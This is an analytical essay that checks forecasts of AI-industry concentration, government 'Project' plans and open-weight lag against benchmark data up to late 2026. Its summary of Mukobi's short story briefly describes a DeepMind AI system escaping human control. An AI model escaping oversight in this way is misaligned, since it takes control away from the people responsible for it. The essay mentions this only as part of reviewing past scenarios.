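| A few American companies are far ahead, by a margin worth 10 to 100 times the compute or more | The change comes "in the next couple years", so by about mid-2026 | "Unless they instantly leak the algorithmic secrets" |
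| Two or three players lead, and open models lag by a couple of years | As AGI gets closer | None stated |
| China matches American capabilities | None | China makes AGI a priority, and American companies fail to lock down their secrets |
| The mood in Washington turns sombre, and officials ask whether they need an AGI Manhattan Project | "Somewhere around 26/27" | AI keeps advancing at the pace he expected |
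| Some form of government AGI project exists | "By 27/28", or in another passage "late 26/27/28" | The same |
| The leading companies "voluntarily" merge, and Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | No separate date; part of The Project | The same |

The two dates given for The Project don't quite agree. It should start about now, in December 2026, on the earliest reading, and by the end of 2028 on the latest.

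Aschenbrenner expected "a more suave orchestration" than literal nationalization with researchers on the military's payroll, although he didn't rule that out. The companies might deal with the Defense Department as Boeing or Lockheed Martin do, or they might form a joint venture with the big cloud providers and the government. He put quotation marks around "voluntarily" when he described the companies' merger, and compared it to the safety commitments that AI companies had "voluntarily" made to the White House in 2023. He noted that this arrangement would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, because private companies help make parts of nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. Once the danger had passed, the companies could sell civilian products, as Boeing did after building bombers.

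The caveat makes the prediction only somewhat easier to fulfil. In his account, the leading companies merge, a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure location, and a trillion-dollar cluster is built in record time. The merger and the cluster would both be hard for outsiders to miss. If every large AI company signed a contract with the Pentagon but kept competing with the others, The Project as he described it would still not exist.

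The "unless" in the second row makes that prediction harder to judge, because Aschenbrenner predicted in the same chapter that the secrets would leak. A narrow gap in 2026 should count in his favour only if there is separate evidence of leaks, such as an indictment or a company's own account of a theft, since rivals may have caught up through good research. Secrets that reached Beijing could explain why China had caught up, but not why American companies had stayed level with one another. Explaining that would require leaks inside the United States, for instance through the indiscreet talk at San Francisco parties that Aschenbrenner also complained about.

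### What critics objected to in 2024

Less than three weeks after the essay's release, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) listed its main claims for general readers, including the predicted leak within 12 to 24 months.

*AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), published in August on the national security site Lawfare, disputed Aschenbrenner's date for AGI but mostly did not challenge his forecast about the industry. Kannegieter argued that Aschenbrenner had made four leaps of faith: that GPT-4 was as smart as a bright high school student, that language models can reason, that training data would not run short, and that researchers would stop models from making things up. He cited a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. Models have since overcome most of the weaknesses he used as examples, and his claim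 that language models can't reason now looks wrong.

Kannegieter's point about policy has lasted better. He argued that leaders who believe a contest for world power will be over in three years can justify nearly anything, including nationalizing the companies, keeping out foreign researchers and banning some large models. With ten more years, people could develop safety methods and governments could build some trust. He also noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis, which is a reason to check Aschenbrenner's argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

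A later date for AGI would delay The Project, but the reasons for it would remain. The delay might do more to weaken the forecast that a few companies will pull ahead of the rest, because secrets would have more time to spread, though Kannegieter did not pursue this argument.

*Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1*, a reader's commentary, objects to that forecast on the grounds that the companies will diverge only if nobody hacks them and their ways around the data wall don't leak "or become mainstream". The commentator held this with moderate confidence, marked as 40%. Aschenbrenner had an answer on hacking because he had predicted it himself, but he had much less to say about methods becoming mainstream. That can happen when employees change jobs, when somebody publishes, or when several teams try the same obvious idea. Dubach returned to this last case in 2026.

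Other critics doubted the politics. *The AI guys meet national security*, a blog post from the week after the essay came out, points to the permits, environmental approvals and antitrust problems that a trillion-dollar cluster would involve. It argues that Aschenbrenner could ignore these only by assuming a "political singularity", in which America's polarized politics and slow regulators stop mattering by 2027 or so. His best reply is Covid, which showed that Congress can spend trillions within weeks once everyone can see the danger. But Covid did not show that the government can get fierce competitors to merge or get power plants built quickly.

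In July, Deogin (2024) argued in *Against Aschenbrenner* that The Project was more than a description. In Deogin's view, a widely read forecast that the state must take charge and beat China encourages officials to see AI as a matter of national security, which makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. Deogin drew on the scholar Nathan Sears, who argued that twentieth-century governments failed to remove threats to all of humanity because they treated them as threats to the nation.

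If Deogin is right, the appearance of something like The Project would be weaker evidence for Aschenbrenner's theory than it looks, since officials might have created it because they had read his essay. This is less of a problem for his claims about companies, because an essay can influence officials much more easily than it can put a rival developer two years behind.

### Other roles for the state

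Some other texts of the period shared Aschenbrenner's worry about security or about China but gave the government a different part.

*Scale Was All We Needed, At First* (Mukobi, 2023) is a short story, posted in December 2023 and again in February 2024, in which the government arrives too late. It is perhaps more useful here to students of AI safety than a policy paper, because it shows secrets spreading in several ways at once. OpenAI makes a breakthrough, and Google DeepMind soon makes a similar one independently. Anthropic gets there too, probably because scientists talk and change employers. Then hackers, apparently with Russian help, steal an early version of OpenAI's model and its design documents. The files turn up on file-sharing sites, and Chinese developers and small American firms join the race.

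In Mukobi's story, DeepMind automates AI research first, thanks to its computing power and private data, but nobody has a protected lead like the one Aschenbrenner described. The US government founds a Superintelligence Defense Institute only after DeepMind's system has escaped, to deal with that system rather than build one. The story's date for AGI, January 2025, *failed*. Mukobi had called the story hasty and expected most of its guesses to be wrong.

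In *Soft Nationalization*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, Cheng and Katzke (2024) expected the government to tighten its control step by step and leave the companies in private hands. They listed thirteen groups of policy tools. The mild ones include reporting duties and one-off contracts. Stronger ones include government approval before large training runs and government appointees on company boards, for which they cited the 2008 rescue of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The strongest would have a federal agency absorb the companies' AI teams.

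*Soft Nationalization* gave several reasons to think the government would stop short of ownership. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI teams were closely integrated with the rest of their business. American policymakers tend to credit private competition for the country's lead in AI, so they would fear that ending the competition would lose the lead. And if the government wants only certain kinds of control, it can get them more cheaply without ownership. In a reply to a commenter, a co-author said the paper's central idea was that owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it.

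Cheng and Katzke read The Project as a plan to consolidate and nationalize all frontier research, which is a little unfair given Aschenbrenner's remarks about Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The larger disagreement is about how many companies remain. In Aschenbrenner's scenario the leading companies merge into one effort, whereas under soft nationalization OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta can keep competing while officials monitor and control them more closely.

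Soft nationalization is also a much safer prediction, because it has no dates and its authors accept that the line between regulation and nationalization will blur, so almost any new rule fits it. It would be wrong if the government stayed out altogether, or if it took ownership without trying lesser measures first. In early 2026, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI brought the question of nationalization into public view, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts.

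The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, released on November 19, 2024, took up the comparison with the atomic bomb. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. All twelve members of the Commission, which investigates relations with China and advises Congress, voted for the report. The recommendation came about two years before Aschenbrenner expected the question of an AGI Manhattan Project to be on everybody's mind, but it came from advisers to Congress, not from the sombre Pentagon he described.

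The recommendation's details are closer to ordinary defence procurement than to the Manhattan Project. The executive branch would get the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX rating", which puts orders for them ahead of other customers' orders. The recommendation doesn't call for a merger or a secure research site, and it sets no date. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, confirmed in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies. He added that the Commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

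The Commission considered the United States and China "neck and neck", with the leader varying from one key technology to another, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, thought that America was well ahead in AI but about to give its lead away through leaks. A government that shares the Commission's view will want its companies to go faster, while one that shares Aschenbrenner's will want tighter security at those companies, even if this slows them a little.

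The Commission's plan to contract with separate companies would leave the country's computing power divided among competitors, which may not be the quickest way to speed up AI development. Epoch AI's later *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that putting that computing power under one organization would by itself probably bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year.

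## The number of leading companies and the gaps between them, 2023 to 2026

The scenarios differed on how many companies would lead. Kokotajlo's story had OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind roughly level in 2022. Aschenbrenner expected two or three leaders to pull ahead of the rest. For convenience, Cotra and Karnofsky wrote about a single company, Magma. Epoch AI's index covers most of the important public models since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, enough to check which companies led and by how much.

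### Who had the best public model

The table lists each time a different company took the highest score, according to Epoch AI's data as of September 1, 2026.

| Date | New leader | Model | Score | Days the company stayed on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 352 |
| February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 40 |
| April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 72 |
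| June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 84 |
| September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 136.6 | 200 |
| March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 16 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 147.1 | 216 |
| November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 23 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 180 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | Still on top on September 1 |

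OpenAI ranked first for 1,020 of the 1,183 days (86%) between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. It could be called dominant by rank, but the margins were mostly small, and some of the changes in first place may be noise. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, while Epoch's 90% ranges for the two models are seven and nine points wide. When Fable 5 came out, ProPakistani (2026) reported that it led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, 161 to 160. Epoch has since recalculated both scores, and the lead is now 0.8 points, or less than a month of progress.

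GPT-4 gave OpenAI the only long period of real dominance. No other company matched the model for almost a year, and Google took 14 months and Meta 16. OpenAI also led for 216 days in 2025, because no other company fully matched o3 until Gemini 3 Pro, but xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 after twelve weeks.

The company with the top score changed twice more in the autumn of 2026. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI took the lead when GPT-6 Astra scored 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic at 164. Anthropic regained the lead on November 9 with Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI points out that every company that has led since 2023 is American.

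Of the companies on Kokotajlo's list, OpenAI and Google are still near the top five years later, while Facebook, now Meta, has fallen behind. The list did not include Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded earlier in 2021, or xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. The company that led in November 2026 was not on the list.

Meta was closest to the top in July 2024, when its Llama 3.1 scored 1 point less than the best model. The following April its Llama 4 was almost 12 points behind, or ten months of progress at the usual rate. Epoch's data includes no new Meta model for the next year, until Muse Spark in April 2026, which was 6 points behind. xAI's Grok 2 was 12 points behind OpenAI's o1 at the end of 2024, but seven months later Grok 4 was almost level with the leader. By August 2026 xAI's best model had fallen 6 points behind.

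### How many companies count as leading

The number of leading companies depends on how close to the best model a company has to be. This section counts a company as leading if its best public model is within three, six or twelve months' worth of points of the best model anywhere, with a separate count for each threshold. Epoch estimates progress at 14 points a year since September 2024, so three months equals 3.5 points. For 2023, the section uses the slower rate of 6 points a year. The counts include Chinese and open-weight developers on the same terms as other companies.

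| Date | Best model | Companies within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2023 | GPT-4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| December 31, 2024 | o1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| December 31, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| June 30, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| September 1, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 6 | 10 |

On September 1, 2026, the number of leading companies was two, six or ten, depending on the cutoff. Anthropic and OpenAI were within three months of the top. Google, xAI and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba were within six. Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and the American startup Thinking Machines were within twelve. Meta and DeepSeek missed the six-month cutoff by only 0.3 points, which means little because Epoch's 90% ranges for recent models are typically four to six points wide.

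The six-month count also changes sharply over short periods. It tripled between June and September because four companies released new models in July and August while the best score did not change. A count taken just after the leader's release will look like a duopoly, even though it may include many more companies two months later.

Measuring lags the other way, by counting back, gives much the same table. A company is then within six months if its best model at least equals the best one available six months earlier. Eleven of the fifteen numbers stay the same, two change by one, and one can't be calculated without scores from 2022. The only big change is at the end of 2024, when counting back puts six companies within six months instead of one. OpenAI's first reasoning models had just raised the best score from 130 to over 136 in a single step. Six companies had passed the old record by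 December, but none except OpenAI was near the new one.

The right window depends on what the number is used for. Aschenbrenner's "2-3 or so" referred to companies that could afford the largest clusters and had the key methods, and the three-month column is the nearest equivalent. Karnofsky cared about how long Magma had before someone else deployed something similar. His shortest window was six months, and by that measure Magma would have had between one and five competitors in 2025 and 2026. The twelve-month column matters most if the concern is the spread of one dangerous ability. In September 2026, ten companies had models about as good as the best model of a year earlier.

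### The lead in November 2026

*The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, reported on November 11, 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on release, against 169 for the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. The usual conversion is

lead in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ yearly rise in points

which gives 12 × 5 ÷ 14, or 4.3 months. Another estimate by Epoch AI, of about 15 points a year since April 2024, gives 4.0 months. If the yearly rise had doubled to 28 points, the lead would be 2.1 months.

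When the pace of progress doubles, a rival closes the same five-point gap in ability in half the time, so the leader's lead in months is halved. The months matter more than the points for Aschenbrenner and Karnofsky, who both wanted the leader to use its lead for safety tests. A company that could have paused for four months could now pause for only two.

Even the two-month figure was far too long. Eight days after Fable 5.2's release, Epoch reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was about level with Fable. Hong described them as the top two models on the index, though neither met the standard Epoch sets for an employee on Epoch's own work tasks.

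Anthropic's lead can be four months by calculation and still last only eight days. The four-month figure compares two public models on a given day, and it would predict how long Anthropic stays in front only if OpenAI had started work on its next model that day. OpenAI was already well into developing GPT-6.2 Astra. The same thing happened to Google in 2025, when its two records lasted 16 and 23 days. A lead calculated on the day of a release is close to the largest the company will ever have, so it's a poor guide to the company's typical lead.

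Epoch's trend predicted a record score of 168 for November 12, with a 90% range from 164.5 to 174, so Fable 5.2's score of 174 was at the very top of the range. But a change Epoch made to its statistical method on November 4 may explain part of this. GPT-6 Astra's score had risen from 166 to 169 since Epoch first scored it, although the model had not improved. If the change raised all the highest scores by about 3 points, Fable 5.2 would have scored around 171 on the old scale, which would not be unusual. The gap between two models scored together is therefore more reliable than a comparison with an older trend line.

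*AI 2027* imagined the leader's competitors three to nine months behind. AI Futures' *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) says the race seemed closer than that at the end of 2025, "more like a 0-2 month lead between the top US AGI companies".

They didn't say how they arrived at this figure or which company was ahead. A commenter complained that they hadn't named the leader, and doubted that any company could be called that, since the companies had concentrated on different things. On Epoch's scores, Google's best model was 2 points, or 1.7 months, behind OpenAI's at the end of 2025. Anthropic's was 5 points, or 4.4 months, behind, and xAI's was 7 months behind. "0-2 months" is therefore about right for the gap between first and second place but too short for the rest, unless one gives extra weight to programming, where Anthropic did better than its overall score.

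Test results support the commenter's point about different strengths. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics with a record score of 170, but Fable 5.1 beat it in software engineering, 167 to 164. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested the November models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering, and they found Fable 5.2 smart but expensive. In scenarios where AI speeds up AI research, the company with the best programming model may gain more than the one whose model has the best average score.

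### Why the companies stay close

Aschenbrenner expected some company to get round the shortage of training text, perhaps by having models practise on problems, and expected secrecy to stop the others from following. Something very like the first part happened in September 2024, a little over three months after his essay came out, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models without publishing how it had trained them. By December its o1 was 7.5 points ahead of any other company's best model. This was the largest gap between first and second place since GPT-4's early days, and was worth over six months of progress.

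The gap then closed in ten weeks. DeepSeek released a reasoning model on January 20, 2025, Google updated its own the next day, and on February 24 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within 0.9 points of o1. The secret technique gave OpenAI a lead, much as Aschenbrenner had said, but secrecy protected that lead for months rather than years.

People have proposed several reasons for this, and the evidence for them is uneven.

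**Staff moving between companies.** Researchers who change companies take their knowledge of methods with them, and California, where most of these companies are based, doesn't enforce agreements that stop them from joining a competitor. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, as did Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, who founded Thinking Machines in 2025. In July 2026 Thinking Machines' first models in Epoch's data scored about as high as GPT-5, which had led the field eleven months earlier. Meta is perhaps the best test. After the failure of Llama 4, it set up a new laboratory in the summer of 2025 and recruited heavily from its rivals. In the twelve months to April 2026 its best score rose by 19.5 points, while the overall record rose by 14. But Meta also spent enormous sums on computing that year, so the new recruits can't account for all of its improvement.

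Most of the companies buy chips from Nvidia, and Google designs its own, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes both. Because they all depend on the same factories, no company can get a generation ahead in hardware. Shared suppliers don't explain how methods spread, though, and having chips isn't enough to keep up. Meta was one of Nvidia's largest customers when it fell ten months behind.

Even a company that hides its methods has to show what its product can do, which tells rivals which idea is worth pursuing. The response to o1 fits this explanation. Three rivals followed within about five months, including one in China, where few OpenAI researchers were likely to be looking for a job. The timing fits equally well with several teams having already had the same idea, which is Dubach's explanation for why locking down American companies wouldn't stop competitors. The two explanations are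 hard to tell apart from outside, but the difference hardly matters for a forecast because the lead is short either way.

Similar spending would explain similar results among the leading companies, but their revenues have not been similar. According to Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If the two had equal revenue in 2026, these rates imply that OpenAI's was about eight times as large two years earlier, yet Anthropic had the best model in the summer of 2024. Investors' money made up part of the difference, but a company with much less revenue could evidently keep up, at least at 2024 prices. This may stop being true as training gets more expensive, which would make Aschenbrenner's two or three leaders more likely.

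Some of the closeness may also come from how it is measured. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* warns that developers can optimize for particular benchmarks, which makes some models look more capable than they are. If all the companies train for the same tests, their scores will be closer than their abilities. Saturation also makes scores closer, since two models that get nearly everything right on a test look the same even if one could do much harder work. I think these effects are real but too small to hide a lead of years, because Epoch keeps adding harder tests and the leader keeps changing on those too.

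### Reasons the leads may yet widen

Everything so far covers only models available to the public, and companies also have better models that they haven't released. OpenAI announced o3, with test results, in December 2024 and released a version of it in April 2025. It therefore already had a better model when Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly matched o1 in February 2025. The released version of o3 scored 5.3 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a gap equal to four and a half months of progress. The ten weeks that rivals took to catch up with o1 understate OpenAI's lead that winter.

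Anthropic did something similar in 2026. By mid-April it had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was not on general sale. The model scored 5.8 points above the previous trend on the company's own version of the index, or about five months ahead of it. General customers got that class of model on June 9 with Fable 5, which Anthropic described as a Mythos-class model "made safe for general use". So for at least part of the spring, OpenAI led the public ranking while Anthropic may have had the stronger model. A commenter on the AI Futures post had guessed a few months earlier that customers waited only about a month for the best programming models, but the wait for a Mythos-class model was longer.

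Hidden models matter most if a company can use them to build the next ones faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence that this has begun. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, omitting the restriction to well-specified tasks.

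Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

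If Anthropic alone had sped up, its lead would grow quickly. If it and a rival started level, and it gained 28 points a year while the rival gained 14, it would be 7 points ahead after six months and 14 points ahead after a year. Those leads equal six months and a year of the rival's progress. The divergence Aschenbrenner predicted would then happen, a little later than he expected and more because of automated research than because companies kept their methods secret.

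If rivals have sped up equally, no gap opens, and METR's evidence doesn't show whether they have. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Catching up could also account for some of Anthropic's rise. In early October 2025 its best public model was 3.4 points behind OpenAI's, so more than a fifth of the 15.6 points it gained by June 2026 only brought it up to where OpenAI already was. OpenAI also matched Fable 5.2 within days of its release, which is evidence against Anthropic already pulling away from everyone.

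Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders therefore can't check the estimate. The redactions suggest that Anthropic believes it knows things its competitors don't, as Aschenbrenner's theory requires, though a company has strong reasons to be overcautious. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) highlights another METR finding, that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also calls it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

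Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of its own progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. In an interview published on November 29, senior executive Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

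Both statements could be true if AI's help has replaced other sources of progress that were drying up. The October report deserves more weight because it rested on internal measurements, while the November one rested on an executive's remark. If the October report is still accurate and METR is right about Anthropic, Google should fall further behind during 2027. If Google doesn't, either the speed-up at Anthropic is smaller than METR thinks or Google has sped up too.

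### Grading the single leader and the divergence

None of the scenarios from 2021 to 2024 predicted a single dominant company. The industry roughly had one in 2023 but not from early 2024 on, so a forecast of one dominant leader for 2024 to 2026 would have failed. Cotra and Karnofsky's Magma was never a forecast, so it doesn't count as a failed one.

Aschenbrenner did predict that companies would diverge. The stronger part of his prediction was that the leaders would be ahead by the equivalent of 10 to 100 times the compute by about mid-2026. For the gaps between American companies, this *failed* by a wide margin. He equated a year of better methods with 3.2 times the compute. At that rate, Google's lag of almost seven months in June 2026 was worth a factor of 1.9, and even the lag of xAI, fifth among the American companies, was worth a factor of only about 2.3. He had made an exception for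 instant leaks, and the rapid copying of o1 could look like one, but without separate evidence of leaks the exception doesn't save the prediction.

The weaker claim, that the gaps would grow, also failed for first and second place, where the gap shrank from 1.2 points in June 2024 to 0.8 two years later. The gap between first and third place fits the claim better. Google was third on both dates, and its gap to the leader grew from 2.8 points to 7.9. But the whole field was moving faster by 2026, so Google's lag in months grew much less, from 5.7 to 6.7, and by September it had cut the gap to 5.4 points. Two companies may have begun to separate from the others, though this rests on one summer's data and is much less than he predicted.

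His figure of two or three leading players is *not yet due*, because he tied it to the approach of AGI and gave no year. The three-month count has been two since the end of 2025, which fits his figure, but the six-month count was six in September 2026, which is too high.

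## Open-weight models and their lag, 2024 to 2026

Aschenbrenner expected secrecy to leave open-weight models a couple of years behind the frontier. In July 2024, a month after his essay, Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that a closed model had first reached the same score 71 days earlier. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the lag was 64 days. On this measure, the lag was about the same after more than two years of secrecy. Other measures give longer lags, but none longer than ten months.

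### The estimates in order of date

Most estimates of the lag count back to the date when a closed model first matched the open model's score. Raschka counts from the day a model's weights became public and uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's figures are averages over a period, so they include months when open models don't improve but closed ones do. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) looks back at 18 benchmarks.

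The US and UK governments run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and put the results on a scale much like Epoch's. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only how well models can attack computer systems. It published its first public comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compares open and closed models on a version of Epoch's index built for the same skills.

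Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks a model can finish half the time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a narrower test, in which models reason about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

| Date | Source | Open-weight models | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Raschka | Llama 3.1 405B | Artificial Analysis index | 2.3 |
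| January 2025 | Raschka | DeepSeek-R1 | Same | 4.3 |
| January to September 2025 | AISI | Several | Cyberattack tests | 6 to 10 |
| January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best on each day | Epoch's index, average | 3 |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks | 8 |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best on each day | Epoch's index, average | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| June 2026 | Dborin | Best in each month | Average of 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 |
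| July 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.1 |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Several | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Several | Furniture photos | About 7 |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyberattack tests | 6 to 7 |
| November 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis index | 2.1 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Amazon Ergo | Same | 5.7 |

Raschka's figures measure the lag on the day the weights came out. The lag then grows by a day for every day without a new open release, so Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind at release, was 93 days behind by December 3.

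Mozilla's figure takes one more step. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could, and the closed models' limit was doubling every 5.5 months. The lag is the time the closed models had needed to grow by that factor:

lag = 5.5 × log₂(1.74) = 4.4 months

Mozilla estimated that the open models' limit was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the open models would catch up in about eleven months, in the summer of 2027.

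There is good reason to doubt extrapolations of the gap between open-weight and closed models. In June 2026, Dborin extended the trend in the shrinking gap on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it would reach zero on December 3, 2026. He didn't take the date seriously, because the average gap across all 18 benchmarks had stayed flat. On December 3, Raschka used a related index from the same firm and found a gap of three months.

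### Why the answers differ

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and estimates of its lag depend heavily on the test used. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares it with earlier closed models on Artificial Analysis's main index. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses the agency's own tests and quotes the developer's claim.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at about the same level | Lag in months |
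|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own results | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 or less |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| Short cyberattack tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Cyberattack tests (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| All fields (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| Attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

The developer's own figure is the lowest. DeepSeek's results for V4 Pro likewise put it two months behind, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. V4 Pro did much worse than Opus on two tests whose questions are not public, scoring 46% against 63% on abstract puzzles and 44% against 60% on rewriting programs in another language. CAISI had chosen its tests beforehand, so it didn't select the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

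Epoch AI has also seen evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. The private tests may also measure something different, because rewriting a program takes many steps and closed models may be better at long tasks. AISI's results fit the second explanation, since GLM-5.2 was further behind on simulated attacks of up to 32 steps than on short tasks. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks.

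The estimated lag also depends on how an evaluator combines the tests. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight, and the puzzles were the only test of abstract reasoning, so they made up a fifth of V4 Pro's result. CAISI's published results for GLM-5.2 don't include the puzzles, so part of the apparent drop in the lag from eight months to six may come from the change of tests. On the program-rewriting test, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than V4 Pro.

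A lag in months is also a poor measure of how far a model trails the current best. On CAISI's scale, which converts score gaps into odds, GPT-5.5 had about 13 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. On a task where V4 Pro had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. When GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4's score of 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5 was already at 60.

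Almost all these figures compare open models with closed ones that the public can use. CAISI, however, tested GLM-5.2 alongside Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 57% on a test of writing working attacks on software, against 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21% for GLM-5.2. Raschka counts the lag of Amazon's Ergo from June 9, when Claude Fable 5 went on sale. If Mythos Preview was already as good as Fable 5 in mid-April, the lag was about seven and a half months instead of under six.

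In the other direction, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3's launch in July ended a US lead of six to twelve months. K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 in a comparison of front-end coding. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reported that, on the 35 benchmarks published by K3's developer, Moonshot, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but Fable 5 on only 12.

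A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported much less dramatic results. In 41 attempts to exploit known flaws, K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so 20 times on average. K3 did finish the 32-step network attack once in ten attempts.

In late 2026, open-weight models lag closed ones by roughly two to six months on broad public benchmarks and six to eight months on private tests and long tasks. The second range is the better guide to difficult work, because developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen.

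### Who gives models away, and why

Meta was the leading developer of open-weight models when Aschenbrenner wrote. By the end of 2024 DeepSeek-V3 had passed Llama 3.1 on Epoch's index, and Llama 4, released in April 2025, did not regain the lead. A year later Meta offered Muse Spark only as a service. By then the strongest open-weight models came from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

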